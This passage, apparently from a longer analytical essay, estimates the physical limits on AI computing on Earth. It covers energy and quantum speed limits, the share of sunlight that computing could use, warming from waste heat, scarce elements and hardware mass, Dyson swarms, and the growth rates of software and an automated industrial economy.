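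Landauer distrusted limits of this kind. Sandberg quotes him as saying that anyone could write E = h/t on a napkin and persuade a companion over lunch that it was fundamental, and that "the trouble begins when people publish their napkins". Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, later showed that energy alone doesn't limit computing speed. His quantum computer contains a clock that counts the program's steps. The clock is in a combination of many readings at once, spread over a range about as long as the program, and Jordan adds idle steps at both ends so that the machine starts before any real work and finishes after all of it. As the range moves forward, the computer passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, however long the program is. It therefore finishes in roughly the time its energy would allow for flipping a few bits.

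Jordan's computer needs an extra quantum bit for every step, so a longer program takes a larger machine. He concludes that a real limit on speed must also account for how densely matter can hold information and how fast signals travel, and the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) repeats the point. Both constraints apply to a mind that has to fit into a few metres.

The Margolus-Levitin formula is still a fair guide for conventional gates, and it allows far more speed than a machine could use. A gate with only the Landauer limit of energy, 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, could switch in 58 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10^-15 seconds), or about 17,000 times in a nanosecond. With 10^-19 joules, roughly the energy that holds a chemical bond together, it could switch in under two femtoseconds. Gates much faster than this would need enough energy to break up ordinary matter, so the quantum limit does matter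 indirectly.

Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, with one bit on each nucleus and 10^15 operations per bit per second, could perform 10^40 operations per second. If each operation erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would release 3 × 10^19 watts, about 170 times the sunlight that Earth intercepts. Water flowing over a one-litre cube could carry away 18 kilowatts, enough for about 6 × 10^24 erasures per second, so heat limits a computer of that size long before quantum mechanics does.

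## How much of the sunlight reaching Earth could computing use?

One per cent of the sunlight that Earth intercepts, or 1.7 × 10^15 watts, is a convenient budget for testing the sufficiency claim. It is 85 times humanity's total power use and 31,000 times what data centres used in 2025. The share looks larger when measured in land or heat.

### What one per cent would run

The table assumes that computers receive the whole budget as electricity. The first row counts a brain as 20 watts. The other rows count it as 10^18 FLOP per second, the median estimate that Sandberg cites, and the last also assumes that each FLOP erases ten bits.

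| What uses the power | Computing per second | Brains' worth | Compared with humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines as efficient as brains | depends on what a brain computes | 8.5 × 10^13 | 10,000 times |
| Chips of 2026 | 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^10 | 1.5 times |
| Silicon improved 200-fold | 2.4 × 10^30 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^12 | 300 times |
| Machines at the Landauer limit | 6 × 10^35 bit erasures | 6 × 10^16 | 7 million times |

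The budget is ample only with better chips or a lower estimate of what a brain computes, and the median estimate could be wrong by a huge factor. Sandberg says he once assumed 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP per second for a brain, to be on the safe side. At 10^25, the chips of 2026 could run about 1,200 brains on the whole budget, and even machines at the Landauer limit could run somewhat fewer brains than there are people. At the other extreme, he notes, some people think only the information that reaches consciousness matters, perhaps 40 bits a second or less.

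A brain-equivalent measures power or operations, not intelligence. Eighty-five trillion 20-watt machines could all be running bad programs, or they could be running programs that get far more out of the same operations than a brain does. The table shows that one per cent of the sunlight could power a lot of computing, but it doesn't show what the machines would do with it.

### How much could panels collect?

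Sunny ground receives about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night. A solar panel that converts 25 per cent of this to electricity, and loses a fifth of the result to dust, heat and wiring, delivers 40 watts per square metre. At that rate, the one per cent budget would take 43 million square kilometres of panels, nearly five times the area of the Sahara and more than a quarter of all land. Panels covering the Sahara, which is sunnier than average, would deliver power equal to about a quarter of one per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth.

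Covering all the land on Earth with solar panels would yield about 6 × 10^15 watts but leave no room for fields or forests. That is 3.5 per cent of the sunlight Earth intercepts and 300 times present energy use.

Other estimates are much higher. In 2020 Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, estimated on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium that solar panels over most of the planet, including the oceans, could provide more than a thousand times the energy civilisation uses. He assumed the panels would be at least 30 per cent efficient; the laboratory record is 39 per cent in ordinary sunlight and 47 per cent in concentrated sunlight. A little over half of the light that Earth intercepts reaches the surface, and 30 per cent of that is 2.8 × 10^16 watts, or 1,400 times present use. But he also estimates that clouds, air and slanting light leave only a quarter of the intercepted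 power usable, which would reduce the figure to about 640 times. A thousand is a reasonable round number between the two.

Forethought estimates that solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply around 3,000-fold, to 6 × 10^16 watts. That would require panels to cover the Earth's entire surface and convert nearly two thirds of the light reaching it. No known physical law rules this out. Shulman quotes a theoretical maximum efficiency of 87 per cent for a cell with infinitely many layers, each tuned to a different colour of light, and 72 per cent for one with 36 layers, but nobody has built a cell that comes close to either.

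Forethought's figure is therefore ten times the one for land, almost entirely because of two assumptions. It includes the oceans, which multiplies the area by 3.4, and it assumes near-perfect solar cells, which multiplies the yield per square metre by a little over three. The estimates differ little in their assumptions about sunlight itself.

Shulman expects ocean platforms to cost more than panels on land, and thinks anyone would build on this scale only after a vast economic expansion, perhaps driven by AI and robots. Sunlight would be plentiful. Even the most productive plants and algae convert at most 3 to 6 per cent of it into chemical energy, and he calculates that his panels would collect over a hundred times as much energy as the biosphere.

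Forethought assigns only part of this power to computing. It estimates that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, and that their share could rise a hundredfold while total power rises 3,000-fold. Multiplying the chips' current consumption by both factors gives 1 to 3 × 10^15 watts, roughly the one per cent budget. This is on the low side because the starting share is of electricity, which is only about a sixth of all energy use. If AI took 10 to 30 per cent of all the energy the panels collected, it would have about six times as much.

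### Which kinds of power heat the planet?

A machine civilisation could avoid the shortage of land by using nuclear power or beaming energy down from collectors in space, but its waste heat would then become the constraint.

Some power sources add heat that Earth would not otherwise have received. Fission releases energy that would have stayed in uranium, and fusion reactors might do the same with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. A power satellite collects light that would have missed the planet. But sunlight that the ground would have absorbed turns into heat with or without a computer, and a solar panel changes only where and when that happens. For this reason, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, describe solar and wind power as "thermodynamically safe" for computing.

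They overlook the colour of the panels. A dark panel on pale ground absorbs light that the ground would have reflected back into space. For each joule of sunlight, the extra heat is the fraction the ground reflected minus the fraction the panel reflects. Dividing by the panel's efficiency gives the extra heat per joule of electricity:

extra heat per joule = (ground's reflectivity − panel's reflectivity) / efficiency

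If bright desert reflects 30 per cent of sunlight and a solar panel reflects 10 per cent, the panel absorbs an extra 20 per cent. At 20 per cent efficiency, it therefore adds 0.2/0.2, or one joule of heat for each joule of electricity. A nuclear reactor that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds three joules. Solar power on bright desert thus adds a third as much heat as nuclear power, which is still substantial.

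*Waste Heat and Habitability* uses a similar formula but gets a smaller result, because it treats all the light the panel absorbs as useful power. Balbi and Lingam therefore call their figure a lower bound. They caution that real solar farms can warm or cool their surroundings, depending on the site.

Solar panels on the open sea would add little or no heat, because water is about as dark as they are. According to Shulman, Earth's average reflectivity is close to a panel's, and the danger is in covering ice and snow. Brighter surfaces elsewhere could offset the added heat.

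### How much warming would one per cent cause?

If the whole budget came from fusion or from space, and the power stations wasted nothing, the 1.7 × 10^15 watts would add an average of 3.4 watts of heat per square metre of the globe. Earth receives an average of 340 watts of sunlight per square metre and reflects 30 per cent, so it absorbs 238. It has to radiate the same amount back into space to stay at a steady temperature.

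By the fourth-power law for radiation, 238 watts per square metre corresponds to 255 kelvin, the temperature Earth appears to have from space. The surface is warmer, at about 288 kelvin, because greenhouse gases trap some of its heat. With the extra 3.4 watts, the planet warms until

((255 + ΔT)/255)^4 = (238 + 3.4)/238 = 1.0143

which gives ΔT = 0.9 kelvin. Balbi and Lingam apply the same law to the surface temperature, which makes it 1.0 kelvin.

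Real warming would be greater because warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground. For heavily industrialised regions, Balbi and Lingam's formula gave 0.36 kelvin of warming, while a climate simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54. The difference is probably larger over the long run. The usual central estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide, which traps a little under 4 watts per square metre, eventually warms the planet by about 3 kelvin. At that sensitivity, the budget would cause about 2.6 kelvin of warming.

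Humanity's waste heat is now 0.04 watts per square metre, while the greenhouse gases people have added trap 2.7. Running the one per cent budget on fusion would heat the planet more than those gases do today. A sunshade in orbit could cancel the heat from fusion by blocking about 1.4 per cent of sunlight. It would have to block more than one per cent because Earth absorbs only 70 per cent of the sunlight that reaches it. Balbi and Lingam list sunshades and reflective particles in the atmosphere among the possible remedies, and note that both raise engineering, political and ethical objections.

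### If energy use kept growing

Several writers have asked when growing energy use would make Earth uninhabitable. The table's first three thresholds below 1 kelvin come from *Waste Heat and Habitability*, and the last is the boiling point of water. The amounts of heat follow from the fourth-power law, assuming that the surface starts at 288 kelvin and that there are no feedbacks. The dates assume that energy use grows steadily from today's 20 terawatts and that all of it adds heat.

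| Warming | What happens | Added heat, as a share of intercepted sunlight | Years at 2% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 K | the one per cent budget | 1% | 220 | 30 |
| 6 K | biodiversity might collapse | 6% | 310 | 42 |
| 12 K | large regions become too hot for people and most other mammals | 12% | 350 | 47 |
| 42 K | the planet starts to lose its water to space | 51% | 420 | 56 |
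| 85 K | surface water boils | 127% | 470 | 62 |

Because growth is exponential, the time only about doubles from the top row to the bottom, although the heat needed rises more than a hundredfold. The exact thresholds therefore matter little. Balbi and Lingam conclude that a civilisation whose energy use grows by about 1 per cent a year would make its planet uninhabitable within roughly a thousand years of the start of that growth. Reducing waste heat tenfold would postpone the date by only 230 years at that rate, or by 15 years if energy use grew by 15 per cent a year.

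The growth rate, by contrast, strongly affects how soon energy use reaches a limit. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate the time to each limit as t = k/r, where r is the growth rate and k is the natural logarithm of how many times energy use has to multiply. They define the "Kelvin Limit" as the point at which waste heat brings Earth's surface to 373 kelvin, and find that k is about 10 for this limit. Energy use would reach it in about 1,000 years at 1 per cent growth, or about 67 years at 15 per cent, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand.

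A large fuel supply does little to prolong exponential growth. The oceans contain enough deuterium to meet present demand for 25 billion years. If demand grew by 15 per cent a year, the deuterium would run out in about 147 years, and Earth's surface would boil in less than half that time.

A blog post about the paper, *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), points out that 67 years is an upper bound, because people could not survive anywhere near 373 kelvin. The table shows mammals in serious trouble after 47 years. The model also mixes two temperatures. It gets a k of 10 by starting at 255 kelvin, Earth's temperature as seen from space, and ending at 373 kelvin on the ground. Starting from the real surface temperature gives a k of 9.3, or 62 years.

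A more serious problem is that Nachtrieb and Smith apply AI's growth rate to all the energy the world uses. By their own figures, AI took only 1.5 per cent of electricity in 2024, and world energy use has grown by 2.1 per cent a year since 1964. *The Kelvin Limit* misses this because it assumes the model's starting demand is that of data centres alone. If only data centres grew at 15 per cent a year, starting from 55 gigawatts, they would reach the one per cent budget in 69 years and boil the surface in about 100. In a separate simulation, Nachtrieb and Smith let AI grow at 15 per cent a year and all other energy use at 2 per cent, and solar panels cover the terrestrial surface by about 2100.

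### Should anyone expect such growth?

In 1969 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, whom Balbi and Lingam quote, warned that at the rate of growth at the time, human waste heat would be comparable to the Sun's energy in less than two hundred years. His forecast required growth of at least 5 per cent a year, but growth has since averaged about 2 per cent. If it continues at that rate, waste heat will reach that level more than four hundred years from now, instead of in less than a century and a half. Budyko's arithmetic was sound, but growth slowed long before waste heat could have limited it.

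Nachtrieb and Smith also list reasons why AI's growth might slow. Shortages could make electricity expensive, chips could become more efficient, work could shift from training models to using them, which takes less power per task, and developers could run out of good human-written text. Their calculation includes none of these and keeps growth constant until it hits a physical limit. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) does include a slowdown in its model of AI-driven research. A "braking coefficient" represents limits on energy, heat and data storage, and knowledge production begins to slow once AI uses a significant share of the world's electricity. That seems more realistic than constant growth up to the boiling point, though a self-improving machine economy might be much better than people at overcoming such limits.

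Zhu and Zhu expect AI to add heat but also to prevent some. For instance, a computer that plans better routes for cargo ships might use far less energy than the ships save in fuel. They sketch four futures: society forgoes these savings, reinvests them in more computing, keeps them, or expands computing until heat reaches the maximum Earth can bear. But they don't estimate that maximum or the size of the savings, so their curves are only illustrations.

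Their sequel, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), does give a date. Earth currently absorbs 2.19 × 10^22 joules a year more than it radiates. Zhu and Zhu calculate that another 1.42 × 10^23 joules would bring warming to 1.5 °C. At the current rate, that would take 6.5 years. The imbalance is mostly heat from sunlight that greenhouse gases have trapped, as they partly acknowledge when they name carbon emissions as the main cause. They call it "un-emitted waste heat", but it is about 35 times all the energy humanity uses.

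The countdown therefore reflects climate change and almost none of the heat from computers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that unrestrained AI could shorten it to four or five years. Even to shorten it to five years, computers would have to release heat at an average of ten times humanity's present rate of energy use over those five years, or nearly 4,000 times the rate at which data centres used energy in 2025.

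Waste heat would eventually limit people much more than machines. At 330 kelvin, when Earth would begin losing its water, the Landauer limit is only 15 per cent higher than at 288 kelvin. Chips already run hotter than 330 kelvin, although cooling them would be harder without cold water. So the confinement claim can't rely on heat to stop the machines' growth at a level people could survive, unless the machines care about people or people can still switch them off.

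### When would computing need all the sunlight?

In a working paper, the astronomers Greg Laughlin and Fred Adams and their colleagues estimate that artificial computing alone uses power equal to 2 × 10^-7 of the sunlight reaching Earth, and would need all of it in about a century, according to Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021). That implies growth of about 15 per cent a year, close to the rate Nachtrieb and Smith report for AI. At that rate, starting from the 55 gigawatts of 2025 also gives a hundred years, so computing would need all the sunlight reaching Earth around 2125.

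One way to compare computers with life is to treat life as a machine for copying the information in DNA. By that measure, the biosphere does about a million times as much computing as all artificial devices and is ten times as efficient. But the biosphere has computed at a fairly steady rate over geological time, while artificial computing grows exponentially.

The estimate of a century already allows for chips becoming more efficient. In a later blog post, *Bit operations*, Laughlin finds that supercomputers have become about a thousand times more efficient in twenty years and, on that trend, would reach the Landauer limit in about fifty years. In that time, the combined speed of the ten fastest has grown by a factor of slightly less than ten thousand, so their power use must have grown nearly tenfold. His post *reversible* makes the same point about AI chips. NVIDIA's B200 performs 20 ×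 10^15 operations per second on about a kilowatt, but energy use keeps rising because manufacturers are making so many of these chips.

Computing now grows by about 50 per cent a year on these figures, with roughly 35 points coming from efficiency and 15 from power. If efficiency stopped improving after fifty years, power would have to grow by the full 50 per cent a year to keep computing on the same trend, and computers would need all the sunlight reaching Earth after 65 years instead of a hundred. Reversible computing could postpone that date but would require more devices.

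A date calculated this way is the latest the trend could end, and it could end much earlier. One reader of Centauri Dreams imagined a nineteenth-century economist urging the government to train more blacksmiths because, on current trends, the nation would soon need far more horseshoes. Demand for computing could level off too, although machines that can use more computing to improve themselves would create a kind of demand that horseshoes never had.

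Laughlin, Adams and their colleagues argue that a singularity would require AI to become superhuman and transform civilisation before the energy runs out, so limits on energy will "place significant limits on the development of AI". Their numbers support a weaker conclusion, because the deadline is about a century away and applies to computing as a whole, most of which a singularity might not need. When Anthropic reported that AI systems were completing a quarter of its research and development, the world's data centres were using power equal to about one three-millionth of the sunlight Earth intercepts.

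## How much of Earth's mass would the machines take?

Panels that collected the one per cent budget would cover more than a quarter of the land, but they would be thin, and the Earth has about 12 billion kilograms of mass beneath each square metre of its surface. All the equipment for collecting, storing and using that much power, including the computers, would make up about 2 parts in 10^11 of the Earth's mass. The machines would run short of land and particular elements long before they ran short of matter.

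### Panels, batteries and wires

Solar panels weigh about 11 kilograms per square metre, mainly because manufacturers build them to survive decades outdoors. A machine economy that replaced its equipment every year could instead use a plastic solar film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, stapled to the ground. The film's active layers would be perovskites, crystals that absorb light so strongly that a thickness of half a micrometre is enough. A square metre would weigh 100 grams, including the staples. Nobody makes such films on a large scale yet.

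The film also needs wires, converters that raise the voltage, and batteries for the night. Iron-air batteries are a good choice because their main ingredient is iron ore. Charging turns the ore into metallic iron, which releases the energy as it rusts. If aluminium lines on steel towers carry the power 1,000 kilometres, each watt delivered requires about 5 grams of film, wires and converters, 16 grams of lines and towers, and 29 grams of batteries, for a total of 50 grams.

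Panels on all the land could generate about 6 × 10^15 watts. A system that delivered that much would weigh

0.05 kg/W × 6 × 10^15 W = 3 × 10^14 kg

or 5 parts in 10^11 of Earth's mass. The table lists the elements that might run short. Reserves are the known deposits that companies could mine profitably today.

| Element | Needed for 6 × 10^15 W (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Power at which reserves run out |
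|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 164,000 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |
| Carbon | 22,300 | 1,000,000 | more than all intercepted sunlight |
| Copper | 5,300 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Nickel | 1,500 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Iodine | 540 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Lead | 360 | 95 | 1,600 TW |
| Zinc | 125 | 240 | 11,500 TW |
| Tin | 74 | 6 | 490 TW |
| Caesium | 18 | at most 0.19 | 60 TW |

These elements add up to 1.9 × 10^14 kilograms, or 3 parts in 10^11 of Earth's mass. The remaining mass, about 10^14 kilograms, is mostly aluminium, potassium, silicon, and the oxygen and hydrogen in ore, plastics and battery fluid. The power lines would contain about 17 billion tonnes of aluminium, three times the mass of the copper. Aluminium is abundant, though, making up 8 per cent of Earth's crust.

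The masses in the table are too high for a system that has to fit on land. Iron-air batteries return only about 55 per cent of the energy they take in, and power lines lose some more, so supplying power day and night takes about 50 per cent more panels. Panels covering all the land would deliver only about 4 × 10^15 watts. But the panels might be heavier than the film. Conventional panels covering all the land would weigh 1.6 × 10^15 kilograms, or only 3 parts in 10^10 of Earth's mass.

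### Which elements would run out first?

Demand for caesium and iodine would exceed known reserves at 60 to 70 terawatts, only three or four times the power humanity uses now. Demand for tin and nickel would do so at around 500 terawatts, and for copper at 1,100. The one per cent budget, 1,700 terawatts, would take about 1,500 million tonnes of copper, which is all the copper in identified deposits, including those that are unprofitable to mine today. A system weighing a hundred-billionth of the Earth could therefore use up every known copper deposit, so its total mass is a poor guide to scarcity.

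Substitutes would help with most of these shortages. Only the perovskite layers need caesium, and designers could look for a recipe without it or go back to silicon. Seawater contains about 90 billion tonnes of iodine, over 160 times as much as the whole system needs, though extracting it would cost more. Most of the nickel is in the batteries. Shifting computing work to sites in daylight would eliminate the need for many of them, but each site would then need computers that stood idle at night. Aluminium can replace copper in most cables and windings. It conducts about twice as well per kilogram, although it takes up more room.

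Machines could also mine poorer rock. Producing a tonne of copper now means digging up about 200 tonnes of ore. Average rock in the crust contains about 60 grams of copper per tonne, so a tonne of copper would take 17,000 tonnes of it, over 80 times as much. Producing a kilogram of copper now takes about 37 megajoules. Even if all of that energy use rose in proportion to the rock mined, supplying the whole system with copper would use about a month of the system's energy output. Digging up the rock would leave a pit a kilometre deep and slightly larger in area than Belgium.

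An element is therefore scarce when it is thinly spread and hard to replace, so scarcity depends more on energy and ingenuity than on the planet's mass. For machines with abundant power, the limits of known reserves would make building slower and more expensive but probably wouldn't constrain it permanently.

### What would the computers weigh?

NVIDIA sells AI computers as racks the size of a tall cupboard, each with 72 processors. The computer maker Lenovo lists the weights of the main parts of one model, the GB300. The frame weighs 185 kilograms, the 18 processor trays 29 each, the nine switch trays 17 each, and the two network switches 11.4 each. Together they weigh 883 kilograms, and the rack draws 135 kilowatts, which works out to 6.5 kilograms per kilowatt. This total excludes power supplies, pipes and cables. iFactory's *Complete NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Power Plant Deployment Guide* gives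 3,000 pounds (1,360 kilograms) and about 120 kilowatts for the whole rack, or 11 kilograms per kilowatt.

Cooling and power distribution add to the machines' mass. For the older GB200, Introl's *GB200 NVL72 Deployment* lists 1,500 kilograms for the rack, 400 for the unit that circulates its coolant and 300 for power distribution. NVIDIA (2025) gives the rack's consumption as about 120 kilowatts, so the rack and this equipment together weigh about 18 kilograms per kilowatt. This figure excludes a separate 800-kilogram rack of switches that Introl also lists, because NVIDIA's guide places the switches inside the main rack.

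iFactory and Introl sell equipment and services, and neither explains how it arrived at its weights. They are at least plausible. NVIDIA gives 168 kilograms for a smaller system with eight B300 processors, which is 21 kilograms per processor, and iFactory's rack works out at 19. Rounding up to 20 kilograms per kilowatt gives

20 kg/kW × 6 × 10^12 kW = 1.2 × 10^14 kg

or 2 parts in 10^11 of Earth's mass. This includes some data storage, since each processor tray can hold up to 61 terabytes. The computers would weigh less than the batteries, which come to 29 kilograms per kilowatt. Buildings and outdoor coolers could multiply the figure by ten and it would still be only 2 parts in 10^10.

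The slowest of the reversible computers considered earlier would need 2.4 × 10^15 chips. Even if each chip came with 20 kilograms of equipment, the total mass would be less than a hundred-millionth of Earth's.

As with the panels, the composition of the computers is a bigger problem than their mass. For *From FLOPs to Footprints*, Falk, Corrêa and colleagues (2025) took apart an NVIDIA A100 processor from 2020, ground up the pieces, dissolved them in acid and identified 32 elements. About 90 per cent of the hardware was heavy metals, and the main elements by mass were copper, iron, tin, silicon and nickel.

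An ordinary data-centre server weighs 15.8 kilograms and contains about one kilogram of copper, according to *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks. If AI computers had the same proportion of copper, 1.2 × 10^14 kilograms of them would contain 7,600 million tonnes. That is more than the solar power system needs and five times as much as all identified deposits hold. The proportion may be higher, because AI racks contain many copper cables.

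Much of this copper could be replaced too. The heat sink and circuit board account for nearly all the metal depletion from making an AI processor card, according to results cited in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (2026). A heat sink only has to conduct heat, and many are already made of aluminium.

The precious metals may be harder to replace. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists gold, silver, palladium and tantalum among the materials in AI hardware. The 6 × 10^15 watts would run about 3.6 trillion of NVIDIA's processors. Dividing the world's gold reserves of around 60,000 tonnes equally among them would provide 17 milligrams for each, less than a smartphone typically contains.

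Replacing worn-out hardware makes the shortages worse. Falk and colleagues assume that a heavily used processor lasts one to three years, and the plastic solar film would last about one. Even if the machines discarded and rebuilt everything every year for a century, they would use less than a hundred-millionth of the Earth's mass. But there wouldn't be enough copper or gold to do this, so an economy of this size would have to recycle nearly all its scarce metals.

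Using each processor better also saves material. Falk and colleagues calculate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would take the entire working lives of 1,174 to 8,800 A100 processors, depending on how long each one lasts and how much of its peak speed the training achieves.

### When would machines need to take planets apart?

The Sun emits about two billion times as much power as Earth intercepts, and capturing all of it would take far more material. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with collectors. At Earth's distance from the Sun, they would have to cover a sphere with an area of

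4π × (1.5 × 10^11 m)^2 = 2.8 × 10^23 m^2

Wright notes that a solid shell one centimetre thick at this distance would need roughly the mass of the Earth. A Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate collectors, could be much lighter. At one kilogram per square metre, it would weigh 2.8 × 10^23 kilograms, a little less than the planet Mercury (3.3 × 10^23 kilograms). At 100 grams per square metre, the same as the plastic film, it would weigh about 40 per cent as much as the Moon.

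Collectors closer to the Sun would need less material, because the area they must cover shrinks with the square of their distance from it. At a tenth of Earth's distance, a swarm of one kilogram per square metre would weigh 2.8 × 10^21 kilograms. But a complete shell there would radiate the Sun's whole output from a hundredth of the area of a shell at Earth's distance, so its surface would be at about 1,240 kelvin instead of 390. Wright finds that very small, hot spheres are generally the best use of a given mass, if the equipment can work at those temperatures.

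The computers could easily outweigh the collectors. If a swarm turned a quarter of the Sun's output into electricity, it would supply about 9.5 × 10^22 kilowatts. At 20 kilograms per kilowatt, computers that used it all would weigh 1.9 × 10^24 kilograms, almost six times as much as Mercury and about a third as much as the Earth. Even if every element in Mercury were usable, the hardware would have to be nearly six times lighter per kilowatt for the planet to supply enough material.

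Dyson took the need for such masses seriously. According to Wright, the "crude and clumsy" methods Dyson described to show that the project was physically possible included ways to disassemble planets. Machines that used only the sunlight reaching Earth would not need so much matter. A scenario in which machines dismantle the Earth for its matter therefore assumes that they would use it either to capture most of the Sun's energy or for something other than computing with Earth's sunlight.

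### A small mass can cover a lot of land

Life on land depends mostly on a thin layer of soil and the light that falls on it, and solar panels would take both. One GB300 rack occupies 0.64 square metres of floor, but running it day and night would take about 5,000 square metres of panels, nearly 8,000 times the area. The panels would have to lie in the sun even if the computers were put in tall buildings or underground.

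The next table compares the two shares, assuming 70 grams of equipment per watt (50 for the power system and 20 for the computers) and 27 watts per square metre of panel after losses. Two rows cover three times humanity's combined brainpower, at 10^18 FLOP per second per brain.

| What the panels supply | Power | Share of Earth's mass | Share of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres of 2025 | 55 GW | 6 × 10^-16 | 0.0014% |
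| Three times humanity's brainpower, on silicon improved 200-fold | 17 TW | 2 × 10^-13 | 0.4% |
| The one per cent budget | 1,700 TW | 2 × 10^-11 | 43% |
| Three times humanity's brainpower, on the chips of 2026 | 3,400 TW | 4 × 10^-11 | 86% |

With batteries, the one per cent budget takes up more space than the world's farms and pastures, which cover about a third of Earth's land. For people and wildlife, that is a large share of the planet.

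The machines could take a small share of Earth's mass and still be harmful, because life itself has very little mass. All the carbon in living things weighs about 5.5 × 10^14 kilograms, or 1 part in 10^10 of the Earth. Machines on every square metre of land would weigh about half as much, and they could replace everything that lives there.

The sufficiency claim easily holds for mass, but whether it holds for land depends on the chips. If silicon improves as much as Ho and colleagues think it can, three times humanity's brainpower would need about 640,000 square kilometres of solar panels, or 7 per cent of the Sahara. With 2026 chips, the same brainpower would need nearly all the land outside Antarctica.

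## How quickly could computing grow to these limits?

The one per cent budget is about 31,000 times what data centres use, so computing could grow a great deal before it ran short of sunlight. Much of that growth would need no extra energy. Forethought divides AI progress into better software, better chips and more chips. It measures each in effective compute, which counts halving the operations a program needs as equivalent to doubling the computer's speed.

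| Source of growth | Room to grow, in factors of ten | The same, in doublings | Needs more power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 | 40 | no |
| Better chips | about 6, of which 2 with today's kind of chip | 20 | no |
| More chips, on Earth's energy | about 5 | 17 | yes |

Multiplied together, these gains come to 23 factors of ten on Earth, or 32 if machines captured all the Sun's light. Only five of the 23 require more energy. Each source of gains could also reinforce itself, because AI could write better training programs, design better chips and direct the robots that build them.

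The software figure is the largest and the least certain. Forethought assumes that a lifetime of human learning takes 10^24 FLOP, and in March 2025 it guessed that GPT-6, which didn't exist yet, would need 10^29. If each operation were equally useful, the model would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, so matching human efficiency would gain five factors of ten. Models could also learn more efficiently than people, who spend little of their lives studying and whose brains evolved by blind search. Forethought adds 4 to 10 factors of ten for this, which gives a total of 9 to 15, and uses the midpoint of 12.

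That calculation implies a brain that performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, since 30 years is roughly 10^9 seconds. At the median estimate of 10^18 FLOP per second that Sandberg cites, a lifetime of learning takes 10^27 FLOP, and the room for better software shrinks but is still about a factor of a billion.

### Why better software needs no new power stations

Energy efficiency and available power determine how many operations computers can perform per second, and software determines how much each operation achieves. On 2026 chips, a training run of 10^29 FLOP would use at least 4 terawatt-hours, nearly one per cent of the electricity that data centres used in 2025. If better software achieved the same result with 10^24 FLOP, the run would use 40 megawatt-hours, about what four American homes use in a year.

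The Landauer limit applies equally to both runs, because it doesn't determine how many operations a task requires. Every task presumably requires some minimum number, though nobody knows what it is for anything as complicated as learning. A thermodynamic ceiling on computing therefore wouldn't stop the first stage of a runaway Singularity, in which AI improves its own programs on the computers it already has.

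Something like this is already happening with tasks that AI can do. The energy used per task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the energy-industry site Enlit. Chips become only about 40 per cent more efficient each year, so the remaining improvement, roughly sevenfold, must come from software and smaller models. The fall in energy per task doesn't show that the best models become ten times cheaper to train each year.

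### Would the software loop keep itself going?

If AI did all the research on AI software and the number of chips stayed the same, doubling the software's efficiency would let those chips run twice as many AI researchers. Whether the next doubling came sooner would depend on how much more research it took than the last one.

*The Industrial Explosion* collects figures for other technologies. Under Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, efficiency doubled each time cumulative research grew by 0.2 doublings, or 15 per cent. The economy as a whole needed three doublings of research, an eightfold increase, for each doubling of efficiency. If a doubling takes n doublings of research, each one lasts 2^(n−1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes a year:

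| Research doublings needed (n) | Second doubling takes | Third doubling takes | All 40 doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, as for Moore's law | 7 months | 4 months | under 2.5 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 40 years |
| 3, as for the whole economy | 4 years | 16 years | practically forever |

AI software could resemble either case. *The Industrial Explosion* notes two points in favour of a self-sustaining loop: AI algorithms already double in efficiency at least once a year, and developers can run millions of copies of a powerful system as soon as they have trained it.

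The strongest reason for doubt is that AI research consists partly of experiments, which need chips. A laboratory that doubled its researchers without adding chips might only have a longer queue for its computers. More efficient software would shorten the queue by reducing the computing each experiment needs, but only if the experiments didn't have to get larger. If progress depends mainly on very large experiments, the rate at which factories make chips would limit the software loop.

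AI also doesn't yet do all the research. If it took no time to do the 26 per cent that Anthropic reports, and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 35 per cent faster, by Amdahl's law. At 95 per cent, it would go 20 times as fast. Binder (2026) makes a similar calculation for physical work in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other tasks could move to the remaining one.

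Binder writes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. But he thinks today's systems are not close to AGI (artificial general intelligence, able to do the work people can do at a competitive price), and his attempts to automate his own job have failed. So far, AI seems to be speeding up research that people still direct, which doesn't show whether the loop could sustain itself without them.

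### How fast can an automated economy copy itself?

Building more chips takes factories, power stations and mines, and building those takes more factories. To estimate how fast all this could grow, Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The latest tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns.

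He replaces the workers with robots and computers, which the economy must also produce, and assumes that it reinvests all its output. A method devised by John von Neumann then gives the fastest rate at which all the necessary industries can grow together. In the simplest case, an economy has 100 machines and, after replacing those that wear out, adds new ones at a rate of 48 a year, so it grows at a rate of 0.48 a year. Since the new machines start building at once, the economy doubles in ln 2/0.48 years, or about 17 months.

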